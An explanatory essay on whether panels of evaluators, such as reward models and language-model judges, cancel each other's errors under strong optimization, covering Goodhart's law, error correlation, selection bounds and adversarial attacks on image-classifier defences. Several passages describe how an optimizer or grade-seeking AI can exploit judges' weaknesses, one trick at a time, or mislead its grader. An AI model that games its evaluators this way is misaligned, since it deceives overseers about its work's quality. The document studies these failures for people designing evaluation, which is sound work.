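# Whether Independent Proxy Errors Cancel under Strong Optimization

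## Proxies, their errors and the strength of optimization

Developers of language models often care about qualities they cannot measure directly, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe. They instead use proxies, including models that grade answers, automated tests and human raters with limited time. Every proxy has errors, so developers often combine several and hope that the errors cancel. That hope is harder to justify when a system searches hard for high scores.

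*Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025) describes a typical case. A language model writes 16 answers to a competition mathematics problem. Several other models, each with its own instructions, judge each answer true or false. One checks the solution step by step, for example, while another checks only unit conversions. A program averages the verdicts and keeps the answer with the highest average. In one of the paper's examples, five such models checked a wrong solution. Three found the mistake. One approved the solution without working through it, and the unit-conversion model approved it because the problem had no units to convert. The wrong solution therefore scored 0.4 and would lose to any rival with three approvals.

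The true value, V, is how good an output really is by the goal the designers care about. In the mathematics case V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for V, and an evaluator is the model, test or person that produces it. The proxy error, X, is the proxy score minus V, so a positive error means that the proxy overrates the output. With k proxies,

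proxy_i = V + X_i, for i = 1, …, k.

The aggregate score combines the k proxy scores into a single number. If it is their mean, it equals V plus the mean of the errors. This is true by definition, because each proxy's error is its score minus V. Assumptions are needed only for claims about how the errors behave.

Some errors do not affect which answer is chosen. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) separates a judge's offset on a given prompt, which is the same for every candidate answer, from error that varies between candidates. The offset changes the winner's score but not which candidate wins. Similarly, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a proxy equal to V plus a constant ranks outputs exactly as V does. The varying error may include a shared error, which all judges make on the same candidate, and a part specific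 to each judge. Averaging the judges' scores shrinks the judge-specific parts but leaves the shared error in place. The effective number of evaluators is the number of fully independent evaluators that would reduce error variance as much as the actual panel does.

Averaging also requires a common scale. Reward models, which learn from preference judgements to score outputs, do not share a scale if they learned from different data. This is partly why Lifshitz and colleagues chose true-or-false verdicts.

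### Three meanings of "independent"

A claim that evaluators err independently can mean that their errors are mutually independent, so that learning one judge overrated an answer gives no information about the next judge's error. Real panels can fall well short of this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) attributes the dependence to the answers, since an answer that fools a judge once tends to fool it again and to fool other judges too. The paper therefore gives each candidate answer its own probability of being approved. Verdicts on a fixed candidate are independent draws at that probability, but across candidates the verdicts are correlated.

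The claim can also mean that the errors are independent of the true value, so that good and bad outputs have the same distribution of errors. True-or-false verdicts can meet this condition only if they are never wrong, because the error can only be 0 or −1 for a correct answer (V = 1) and 0 or +1 for a wrong one (V = 0). *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* therefore gives its verifier two rates, one for accepting correct answers and one for accepting wrong ones.

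Finally, the claim can mean that the errors are independent of each other and of V on the outputs that optimization reaches, not only on the ordinary outputs where someone checked this. This version is the hardest to verify, because those outputs may not exist until the search produces them.

Errors can be independent of one another and still depend on the true value V, as in this small invented example. Judge 1 overrates an answer by 4 points if it has a confident tone, and judge 2 does the same if it has a dense list of citations. Each feature takes up room and lowers the answer's true value by 1 point. One answer in ten has the tone, one in ten has the citations, and the two occur independently.

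| Answer | Share of answers | V | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trick | 81% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tone only | 9% | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Citations only | 9% | −1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both tricks | 1% | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The errors are mutually independent by construction, but the mean ranks the answers in exactly the reverse of their true order, because each trick that makes a judge overrate an answer also lowers the answer's value. This reversal happens only when a trick raises the mean error by more than it lowers the value. With five judges and five separate tricks of this kind, each trick would raise the mean error by only 0.8 and still lower the value by 1 point, so the mean would rank the answers correctly.

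A proxy can also pass checks on ordinary outputs and later fail under search. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a case with one good output, worth 0, and many bad ones, worth −1. The judge scores the good output correctly but gives each bad one a positive score γ. The starting model produces a bad output with small probability ε. If ε is 0.001 and γ is 1, the judge's mean squared error on ordinary outputs is ε(1+γ)², or 0.004, and a developer who inspects 200 of them has about an 82 percent chance of seeing no bad ones. But a search that selects the highest-scoring output from a pool will select a bad one whenever the pool contains any. The chance of this is 1.6 percent for a pool of 16 outputs, 63 percent for 1,000 and nearly 100 percent for 10,000. Their case has a single judge, but a panel would behave in much the same way if its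 members made small independent errors on the good output and all overrated the bad ones like this.

The condition becomes stricter when the search uses earlier scores to choose each new candidate. Afrin and Shihab prove bounds on how far the winning answer's score can exceed its quality, and they extend these bounds to such searches. The extension holds only if the panel's mean error remains centred and thin-tailed given the search's history so far. A search that returns to a weakness it has already found breaks that condition.

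### Measuring optimization strength

Optimization strength is how far selection or training moves outputs from the starting distribution. It is easiest to measure for best-of-N, which draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, as in the mathematics case with N = 16. One can report N or its base-2 logarithm, in bits. Each doubling of N adds one bit, so keeping the best of 16 is 4 bits of selection and the best of 1,000 is about 10.

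Researchers often prefer the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also applies to training. Let p(y) be the probability of output y under the starting model and q(y) its probability after optimization. The KL divergence is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over outputs drawn from q. It is zero if nothing has changed, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-N the usual formula is

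KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

The formula follows from ranking the outputs by score. Let u be the share of the starting model's outputs that score below a given output. For an ordinary draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, it has density N·u^(N−1), which is also the ratio q/p. The logarithm of that ratio is log N + (N−1)·log u, and log u averages −1/N under the new density. The average log ratio is therefore log N − (N−1)/N, which is 1.84 nats for N = 16 and 5.91 nats for N = 1,000. Further nats require many more samples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) needed N = 60,000 to reach about 10 nats.

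Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. The KL divergence from this model can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula increases without limit as N grows. The formula is a good approximation when each output is so improbable that the N draws are unlikely to contain repeats, as is likely with long answers.

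Reinforcement learning changes the model instead of choosing from a pool of finished answers. The model writes answers, the score serves as a reward, and repeated parameter updates make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly add a KL divergence penalty to keep the model near its starting point. With penalty weight β, the ideal solution multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the total to 1. If one output scores 10β higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 22,000.

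Selection returns only outputs that the starting model sampled. Training, as Wahi points out, can take behaviour too rare to turn up in any practical pool and make it common across many inputs. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. They found that it grows roughly with log N under selection but with about the square of the number of steps under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, where the divergence was also far larger for a comparable amount of optimization. Changes unrelated to the reward can raise the divergence without improving the result, and a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

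### Mean, minimum and uncertainty-penalized scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares the mean with two more cautious ways to combine proxies. The minimum takes the lowest of the k scores. This protects against overrating as long as at least one evaluator does not overrate the output, but one unduly harsh evaluator can give a good answer a low score. The uncertainty-penalized score is the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores across evaluators, so disagreement lowers an answer's score. The developer chooses the weight λ; 0.5 worked best in the paper's best-of-N experiments.

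The two tricks show when this caution helps. An answer with one trick has scores of 3 and −1, so its mean is 1 and its minimum is −1. Its variance is 4, so its penalized score at λ = 0.5 is also −1. A plain answer scores 0 under every rule. In a pool of 16, selecting by the mean yields a plain answer only 3 percent of the time, while selecting by the minimum or the penalized score yields one 85 percent of the time. An answer with both tricks, however, has two scores of 2, so there is no disagreement to penalize and it wins under every rule. A pool of 1,000 almost certainly contains such an answer.

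### Tails and Goodhart's law

The size of the worst overrating in a large pool depends on the tails of the error distribution. Errors are light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, and one beyond six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one beyond three. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², doubling x makes the error only four times rarer. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also writes a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, and finds that the effect of hard optimization depends on the discrepancy's tail.

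Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary management that observed statistical regularities tend to collapse when they are used for control. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. Causal failures involve interventions that change how the measure relates to the goal, and adversarial failures involve other agents with their own goals. Regressional and extremal failures can arise from selection alone.

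In the regressional variant, choosing a high proxy score also chooses a high error. If V and X are independent, normal and centred on zero, an output with proxy score s has an expected true value of

s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

With equal variances, an output that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. The scores overstate the outputs' value, but outputs with higher scores are still better on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and treats this variant as the easiest to overcome, since one can use Bayesian reasoning to discount the scores.

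In the extremal variant, selection moves outputs into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. Gao and colleagues give an example closer to language models: a reward model learns from examples in which longer answers are better, and keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. Extremal error can produce overoptimization, in which further optimization raises the proxy score but lowers the true value. Gao and colleagues observed such declines and attributed them mainly to extremal errors, since independent normal noise alone would have let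 the true value keep rising.

Manheim and Garrabrant work with a single metric and remark in a footnote that several metrics follow "similar dynamics". That claim is disputed. Supporters of evaluator panels expect that with enough proxies with different weaknesses, a search can raise its scores little except by improving real quality. Critics expect an intensive search to find the outputs on which all the proxies fail together, or argue that almost any proxy can be hacked. Others hold that neither side can be right in general, because the outcome depends on how the errors are distributed.

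## The view that independent errors average out

The argument for combining proxies dates back at least to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet studied how often a majority of jurors reaches the right verdict. He assumed that every juror has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that jurors err independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the chance of a correct majority rises towards 1 as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 65 percent of the time with 3 jurors, 75 percent with 11 and 98 percent with 101. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

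Unlike a jury, which decides one case, a panel used in a search judges thousands of answers. If a pool contains 1,000 wrong answers, a panel of 101 such judges will approve about 20 of them. A larger panel can prevent this. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded quantities, the chance that a majority of k judges approves a given wrong answer is at most exp(−2k(p − ½)²). For p = 0.6, the expected number of approvals among N wrong answers is therefore at most N × exp(−k/50), which stays below 1 once k exceeds 50 log N (with natural logarithms, as throughout). The panel needs 346 judges for 1,000 wrong answers and 691 for a million, so a pool a thousand times larger needs a panel only twice as large.

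### The variance of a mean

The same reasoning works for numerical scores. Suppose each of k proxies has an error with mean zero and variance σ². If the errors are independent, their sum has variance kσ². Dividing the sum by k divides the variance by k², so the average error has variance σ²/k. Averaging sixteen proxies therefore cuts the typical error to a quarter of that of a single proxy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* recommends averaging measures for this reason, and compares the method to grading a student on several examinations. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also suggests combining metrics to reduce variance. Both papers present the idea as a direction for further work.

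If the errors are correlated, the variance of the sum also includes a covariance for each of the k(k−1) ordered pairs of proxies. With an average correlation of ρ, these add k(k−1)ρσ², and the result is

Var(mean error) = σ² × (1/k + (k−1)ρ/k).

The first term approaches zero as k grows, but the second approaches ρ. If ρ is positive, the variance therefore never falls below ρσ², however many proxies a developer adds. The effective number of evaluators is k/(1 + (k−1)ρ), which cannot exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, close to the figure in the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. An unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6.

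Lowering the correlation between judges' errors can be more worthwhile than adding judges. With four judges, reducing ρ from 0.39 to 0.20 lowers the variance of the mean error from 0.54σ² to 0.40σ², which is close to the 0.39σ² that an unlimited panel would reach at the original correlation. Negative correlation would be better still, since two judges' errors cancel exactly if they are always equal and opposite.

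Keeping judges from communicating does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that jurors who vote in secret still see the same evidence, use the same concepts and sit in the same hot or noisy room. If one juror is wrong, it is more likely that the evidence is misleading and that the others are wrong too. For language-model judges, Afrin and Shihab identify related training data, architectures and preference labels as shared causes of error.

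### From the average output to the selected one

The variance of the mean error describes a candidate picked at random. An optimizer picks the candidate with the highest score, and a high score partly reflects a large positive error. Supporters of panels therefore need a bound on the selected candidate's error, which Afrin and Shihab provide.

Let e₁, …, e_N be the panel's mean errors on N candidates. The proof assumes that each one is sub-Gaussian, meaning that for every number λ,

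E[exp(λe)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2).

The number v is the variance proxy. It equals the variance for a normal error with mean zero and is at least as large as the variance for other errors. The condition implies that the error has mean zero and that extreme errors are, roughly, at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance v.

Now take any positive λ. The exponential of λ times the largest error is one of the N terms exp(λe₁), …, exp(λe_N), and all of these are positive, so it cannot exceed their sum. Its expected value is therefore at most N × exp(λ²v/2). Because the exponential function is convex, exp(λ E[max e]) is no larger than E[exp(λ max e)]. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

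E[max e] ≤ (log N)/λ + λv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log N / v), where it equals √(2v log N). The winner's overstatement is its own error, which cannot exceed the largest error in the pool, so

expected overstatement of the winner ≤ √(2v log N).

Any constant offset the judges share on a prompt adds to this bound. The proof does not require errors on different candidates to be independent, so the pool may contain near-copies.

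A developer may care more about how far the winner's true value falls below the highest true value in the pool. The winner scored at least as high as the candidate with that value, so the shortfall is at most the winner's error minus that candidate's error. This difference is at most the gap between the largest and smallest errors in the pool, and the same proof shows that the expected gap is at most 2√(2v log N).

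With independent errors, each with variance proxy σ², v is σ²/k. The bound on overstatement is then σ√(2 log N / k), and keeping it at or below a level B requires

k ≥ 2σ² log N / B².

To hold the bound at one standard deviation of a single judge's normal error, a developer needs 14 independent proxies for 1,000 candidates, 28 for a million and 42 for a billion. Each doubling of the number of candidates requires about 1.4 more proxies. Holding the bound on lost quality at the same level takes four times as many proxies. The strongest argument for panels is that the number of proxies needed grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of candidates. This depends on the errors being independent. If normal errors have a fixed positive correlation ρ, the variance v of the panel's average error cannot fall below ρσ², so the bound rises with N even for an unlimited panel.

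In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) derived a more general bound on how much selection overstates a result. For example, a scientist who measures 2,000 genes and reports the one most strongly correlated with weight loss will usually overstate that correlation, because the scientist chose it partly for its noise. The average overstatement is at most σ√(2I), where I is the mutual information between the choice and the noisy estimates, a measure of how much the choice depends on them. For a choice among N options, I is at most log N, which gives the same formula, σ√(2 log N). The mutual information reaches that maximum when all options are equally good and the one with the highest estimate is chosen, because the choice then depends only on noise. In simulations with 1,000 estimates, one of which had a truly higher mean, the overstatement shrank as that mean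 rose. Selecting from a pool with large differences in real quality should likewise produce less overstatement than σ√(2 log N).

Afrin and Shihab found a similar gap when they simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and pool size with normal errors. The average overstatement was at most 56 percent of its bound, and the average loss of quality was at most 12 percent of its bound. These simulations test the mathematics under its own assumptions, with at most 8 judges and 32 candidates.

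Russo and Zou's framework also suggests a way to check for overstatement, which arises because the same noise influences both the choice and the reported score. A developer can keep one evaluator out of the selection and use it to score the winner. That score is an unbiased estimate of the winner's true value if the evaluator's errors average zero and are unrelated to V and to the other evaluators' errors.

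### A million candidates

Suppose a developer draws a million candidates whose true values follow a standard normal distribution. Each proxy adds a standard normal error that is independent of V and of the other errors. The mean of k proxies then has variance 1 + 1/k. The highest of a million standard normal draws averages 4.86, so the winning score averages 4.86 × √(1 + 1/k). By the regression formula that Gao and colleagues apply to reward models, the true value accounts for a fraction 1/(1 + 1/k) of that score. The winner's expected true value is therefore

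4.86 / √(1 + 1/k).

For correlated errors, the variance of the mean error replaces 1/k. The table assumes that these errors are still unrelated to V.

| Proxies | Error correlation | Variance of mean error | Winner's expected V | Expected overstatement | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.00 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 5.26 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 4.35 | 1.09 | 2.63 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.06 | 4.72 | 0.29 | 1.31 |
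| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 4.86 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 3.92 | 2.12 | 3.87 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 4.07 | 1.74 | 3.44 |
| Unlimited | 0.39 | 0.39 | 4.12 | 1.61 | 3.28 |

Sixteen independent proxies recover 97 percent of what perfect measurement would find. The gain from adding proxies looks larger when measured by the number of candidates searched. Searching a million candidates with one proxy does about as well as searching 2,000 with perfect measurement. With four independent proxies, the same search does as well as a perfect-measurement search of roughly 85,000 candidates, and with sixteen, just under half a million.

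When errors have a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited panel yields only 4.12, less than four independent proxies would. Correlation alone lowers the return on search but never makes more search harmful. The same panel selects a winner worth 2.7 on average from 1,000 candidates, 4.1 from a million and about 5.2 from a billion, each 85 percent of what perfect measurement would give. The score also overstates the winner's value by more as the search grows, from 1.1 to 1.6 to 2.0, so it becomes a worse guide to how good the winner is.

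### What the argument assumes

The formula for the variance of a mean requires only finite variances, but the selection bound also requires light tails. Afrin and Shihab warn that even an accurate estimate of the covariances does not show that the tails are light, and that heavy-tailed errors can make the bound severely optimistic. Developers can ensure light tails by using bounded scores, since no judge can then be wrong by more than the width of the scale, but the resulting guarantee is weak. On a scale from 0 to 1, errors lie between −1 and 1, which guarantees only that each judge's v is at most 1. With v = 1, a developer would need about 1,400 independent judges to bound the overstatement at 0.1 for a pool of 1,000.

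The worked example also assumes that errors are unrelated to the true value, V. Suppose each judge's error is −aV plus independent noise, so that for positive a the judges underrate good answers and overrate bad ones. Each score is then (1−a)V plus noise, and the mean of a large panel approaches (1−a)V. If a is 0.5, the mean approaches 0.5V, which compresses the scale but preserves the ranking. If a is 1.5, the mean approaches −0.5V and the worst candidate wins, more reliably as the panel grows. The judges' errors are correlated with each other in both cases, so that correlation does not show whether search will help or harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* likewise concludes that the dependence between a goal and a proxy's error can be crucial.

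Afrin and Shihab's selection bound does not need this assumption, because its proof uses only the size of the errors. It holds even when a is 1.5 and V is normal. But the loss it allows grows with N, so it does not rule out a fall in the true value as the search continues.

Finally, the errors must behave the same way on the outputs that the search reaches. Condorcet's theorem has a similar problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a tension between independence and competence. Jurors' votes are plausibly independent only after accounting for everything that influences them all, such as a witness who lies convincingly. But with such a witness, each juror may be right only 40 percent of the time, and a jury of 101 will then be wrong 98 percent of the time. Such cases may be rare enough in ordinary trials for juries to do well overall, but a search for high scores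 will not necessarily keep comparable cases rare.

For a search that uses earlier scores to choose its next candidate, Afrin and Shihab state the requirement precisely. Let H be everything observed before candidate j, including earlier candidates and their scores. For every candidate and every λ, the panel's mean error must satisfy

E[exp(λe_j) | H] ≤ exp(λ²v/2).

Averaging over all possible histories H recovers the original sub-Gaussian condition for each candidate, so the rest of the proof is unchanged. The search may therefore use what it has learned to move towards better answers, but not to predict the panel's errors. If the search learns from earlier scores that a closing summary inflates the mean score by half a point, and adds a summary to every later answer, the expected error given H is 0.5 instead of zero.

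The result covers a finite list of proposals. Afrin and Shihab do not extend it to a model that trains repeatedly against its evaluators, because training can move the model towards outputs on which the evaluators are no longer calibrated. A developer also cannot verify the condition from the panel's scores alone. If one adds some quantity to each candidate's true value and subtracts it from every judge's error, the scores stay the same, so they are compatible with different shared errors. Telling these errors apart requires outside evidence about V or further assumptions about the errors.

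## The view that a strong optimizer finds where all proxies fail together

Critics of evaluator panels doubt that errors average out on the outputs an optimizer selects, even if they do on ordinary outputs. A high aggregate score can come from real quality or from flaws in the proxies, and a search for high scores selects for either one. As the search widens, the critics expect it to reach outputs so unusual that every proxy overrates them at once.

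### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, named this problem Goodhart's curse. The essay *Goodhart's Curse* combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, a term from decision analysis for the tendency of the highest of many estimates to be too high. Picking the highest estimate also favours actions whose estimates are noisy. In the essay's example, five actions are each worth $10, and estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest of the ten estimates will probably belong to an action that loses money.

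Averaging helps in this example, but a longer list of actions can undo the gain. With normal errors and one estimate per action, the choice is bad about 90 percent of the time. Averaging 16 independent estimates of each action reduces this to 44 percent, and averaging 100 reduces it to less than 1 percent. If the list grows to 1,000 actions of each kind, the choice based on 100 estimates per action is bad about two times in three. With 200 estimates per action, this falls to less than 1 percent. The earlier example with a million candidates did not have this problem because every candidate's errors had the same typical size.

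Yudkowsky's claim also covers mistakes in how people define the proxy, which repeated estimation cannot remove. A more powerful AI searches a larger space of options, so it can exploit smaller mistakes. In the essay's example, an AI maximizes smiles as a proxy for happiness. Making people happy would produce more smiles than usual, but filling the world with microscopic smiling faces would produce vastly more. This is an example of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly claims that trained models may behave roughly as intended in many situations and still fail badly under strong optimization pressure.

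The essay's closest case to a panel is an AI that is uncertain about its goal and avoids options where that uncertainty is high. Uncertainty-penalized scores work much like this, treating disagreement among evaluators as the warning sign. Yudkowsky objects that the AI's uncertainty is only a proxy for how wrong it is, so a wide search will favour options about which the AI is confident but mistaken. In his example, a young AI knows little about human brains and therefore takes people's protests as evidence about their values. A later version scans a brain, concludes that heroin best satisfies its programmed definition of human values, and no longer treats protests as informative. Extreme caution could avoid this but might stop the AI from acting at all. Its programmers might then make exceptions for cases that seem safe, and a search could exploit those exceptions.

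Similarly, if the members of a panel learn from more and more of the same data, they will tend to disagree less, but they will keep any errors the data contain.

Yudkowsky concedes that no one has convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. The essay's counterexample is the normal case described earlier, in which outputs with higher scores are still better on average. The curse therefore depends on how the proxies behave at the extreme.

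### Agents that aim for high grades

A related argument concerns AI systems that search for plans with high grades. Suppose developers want diamonds and build an actor that proposes plans and a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the actor's only goal is the highest grade, misleading the grader serves that goal just as well as making diamonds. An actor that wanted diamonds would have no reason to look for plans that mislead its own estimates. The argument still allows some uses of grades, because a person who thinks of three plans and picks the most promising one is not searching all possible plans for the one that most distorts their judgement.

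In a 2022 online discussion of this argument, one participant suggested an ensemble of graders that start from different initial settings or receive different information. The actor would look for plans with a high average grade and little variance between graders. The participant expected larger and more diverse ensembles to work better, but suspected that a superintelligence could still exploit them. A more basic objection raised in the discussion was that none of the graders embodies the goal itself, so the actor still tries to trick the graders while they try to avoid being tricked.

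That objection would apply even to a panel that no practical search could fool, because it concerns the incentive to fool the panel, not the difficulty of doing so. Some participants replied that planning is too useful to give up. One summary of the debate added that a system that considers only two or three plans is not necessarily safe either, because its safety depends on how it generated them. The difficulty of fooling a panel still matters to a developer who uses one to select outputs, and simple arithmetic shows how much it can vary.

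### The cost of fooling every proxy

Suppose each proxy wrongly approves one bad candidate in 1,000, independently of the other proxies, and the developer accepts only candidates that every proxy approves. The chance that all k proxies approve a given bad candidate is (1/1,000)^k. A blind search, which draws candidates at random, must draw 1,000^k bad candidates on average to find one that every proxy approves. Each additional proxy multiplies the number of draws by 1,000, which adds about 10 bits of selection. Five proxies would require 10^15 draws, or about 50 bits. The largest best-of-N experiment by Gao and colleagues used 60,000 samples, or about 16 bits.

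Now add a flaw that all the proxies share, so that one candidate in a million fools every one of them. The chance that a candidate fools the whole panel is then about

(1/1,000)^k + 1/1,000,000.

| Proxies | Average tries, independent failures | Average tries, with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 2 | 1 million | 500,000 |
| 3 | 1 billion | 999,000 |
| 5 | 10^15 | 1 million |

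With the shared flaw, adding a second proxy makes the search about 500 times longer, and adding a third doubles that length. All further proxies together lengthen the search by about 0.1 percent.

Ordinary tests would probably miss this flaw, since a sample of 10,000 outputs has only a 1 percent chance of containing it. The flaw also raises the correlation between any two proxies' failures to only about 0.001, so a panel of five still counts as 4.98 independent evaluators. Yet fooling the panel takes a million tries instead of 10^15. The correlation reflects how errors behave across typical outputs, so it is a poor guide to how long a search must run to find a rare output that fools all five proxies.

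Human feedback is one plausible source of shared flaws. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a model that faithfully learns their ratings also learns their errors. Proxies that all learn from human ratings could inherit the same errors, even if the ratings came from different people. This argument does not show how common such errors are. The language-model judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* shared errors even without an optimizer searching for them.

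Blind search also overstates how many tries an optimizer needs if it can build on its successes. Suppose each proxy has its own weakness, and one revision in 1,000 contains the trick that exploits it. Suppose also that several tricks fit in the same answer, as the confident tone and the dense citations did in the earlier example. The optimizer can revise the answer until it exploits one proxy's weakness, keep that change and start on the next. Exploiting all five proxies then takes about 5,000 tries instead of 10^15, even though they share no flaw. If the optimizer keeps whichever trick turns up first, it needs only about 2,300. Each new proxy adds at most 1,000 tries to the total, rather than multiplying it by 1,000 as in blind search.

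The shortcut works only if the optimizer can detect partial success. A mean score makes this possible because it rises with each proxy that the answer fools. If the developer reports only whether every proxy approved, the optimizer cannot detect partial success and again needs 10^15 tries. If the proxies produce numerical scores and the developer reports only the lowest, the optimizer can still see when a revision raises it.

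### Why more search need not mean more false winners

The cost of finding a false winner does not determine how often a search returns one, because good candidates also pass. Suppose one candidate in a million is truly good and passes every proxy, while each bad candidate has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each proxy. Let g be the share of good candidates and f the chance that a bad one passes a given proxy. Among the candidates that pass all k proxies, the share that are false is

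(1 − g)f^k / (g + (1 − g)f^k).

The number of candidates, N, does not appear in this formula. A blind search through a billion candidates finds about 1,000 times as many false passes as a search through a million, but also about 1,000 times as many true ones. They all have the same score, so selection cannot favour the false ones. If the developer picks one at random, more search does not change the chance that it is false.

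| Proxies | False share of passes, independent failures | False share of passes, with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 5 | 1 in a billion | 50% |

When the proxies fail independently, adding the third makes an unreliable panel very reliable, and more blind search does not reverse this. Half the passes remain false under the shared flaw, however many proxies the developer adds. This is a serious failure, but the proportion of false passes also stays constant as the search grows.

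The reply depends on how rare good candidates are. If only one in a trillion is good, four proxies leave half the passes false, and a fifth proxy reduces that share to 0.1 percent. If a task has no good solution, every pass is false, and searching longer only raises the chance that something passes. Developers may well search hardest on the tasks where good outputs are rarest, so long searches and high false shares can occur together without the search causing the errors.

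The critics' conclusion therefore doesn't follow from a large number of candidates alone. It could hold if scores can rise without limit, so that the most overrated output in a larger pool outranks the good ones, as happened with the noisy $100 estimates. It could also hold if the optimizer searches for the flaws, which makes false passes more common relative to true ones. Shared flaws are also enough to defeat a panel, since they limit how much additional proxies can help, but under blind pass-or-fail search the failure rate they cause stays constant as the number of candidates grows.

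### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

Researchers have long searched for flaws in image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that a classifier gets wrong even though it closely resembles one the classifier labels correctly. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences against such images add up to a strong one. Their attacker knew the classifier and all its defences, and used an optimizer to look for the smallest change to each image that would make the classifier fail and that the defences would miss. They measured the size of the change, or distortion, as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

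One of the defences, feature squeezing, classifies the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and flags the image if the three results differ too much. Its developers had reported 99.74 percent accuracy in detecting attacks designed without regard to the defence. When He and colleagues designed attacks to defeat it, they succeeded on every image they tried, both handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The altered photographs had an average disagreement score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 for the originals. This is direct evidence for Yudkowsky's worry about uncertainty, because the search found confident errors. However, all three results came from one classifier, and a panel of separately trained models might disagree more.

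The researchers also attacked a group of classifiers in which specialists covered subsets of the possible labels. They added up the losses of all the relevant classifiers, so progress against any one of them counted, much as in the search that combines a separate exploit for each proxy. The optimizer found images to which the whole group gave the same wrong label. Fooling the group took about 81 percent more distortion than fooling a single classifier.

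In their last test, He and colleagues combined three detectors that different teams had designed separately. The system flagged an image if any detector did, which is equivalent to taking the minimum score. Fooling the unprotected classifier required a distortion of 0.11, and fooling it along with all three detectors required 0.18, still too little for a person to notice. They suspected that the detectors shared weaknesses, so they built images against one detector at a time. Those images also fooled the other detectors, at rates from 18 to 96 percent depending on the pair.

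Combining defences made most of these attacks harder, but by far less than the factor of 1,000 per proxy in the independent case. The comparison is loose because the difficulty of these attacks is measured in distortion, while the factor of 1,000 refers to the number of tries. The attacker could also calculate which pixel changes would most improve its chances, which a search over written answers may be unable to do if it sees only the scores.

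Larger and more diverse ensembles may do better. *ATHENA* (2020) found that the best defence varied with the type of attack, and that two or three defences were unlikely to cover every type. It proposed training many classifiers, each on images altered in a different way, and combining these weak defences with a vote or similar rule. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) suggests this could work because the set of inputs that fool most of the models shrinks as the models become more diverse. It describes the evidence as promising, but adds that most methods require a lot of computation or make the models noticeably less accurate.

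Making each model harder to fool does not necessarily make a group of models more diverse. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks built on adversarially trained models, which learn from adversarial examples, transferred better to other models than attacks built on standard ones. They transferred best to other adversarially trained models. The proposed explanation is that adversarial training leads different models to rely on the same meaningful features of an image, so an attack on those features works against many of them.

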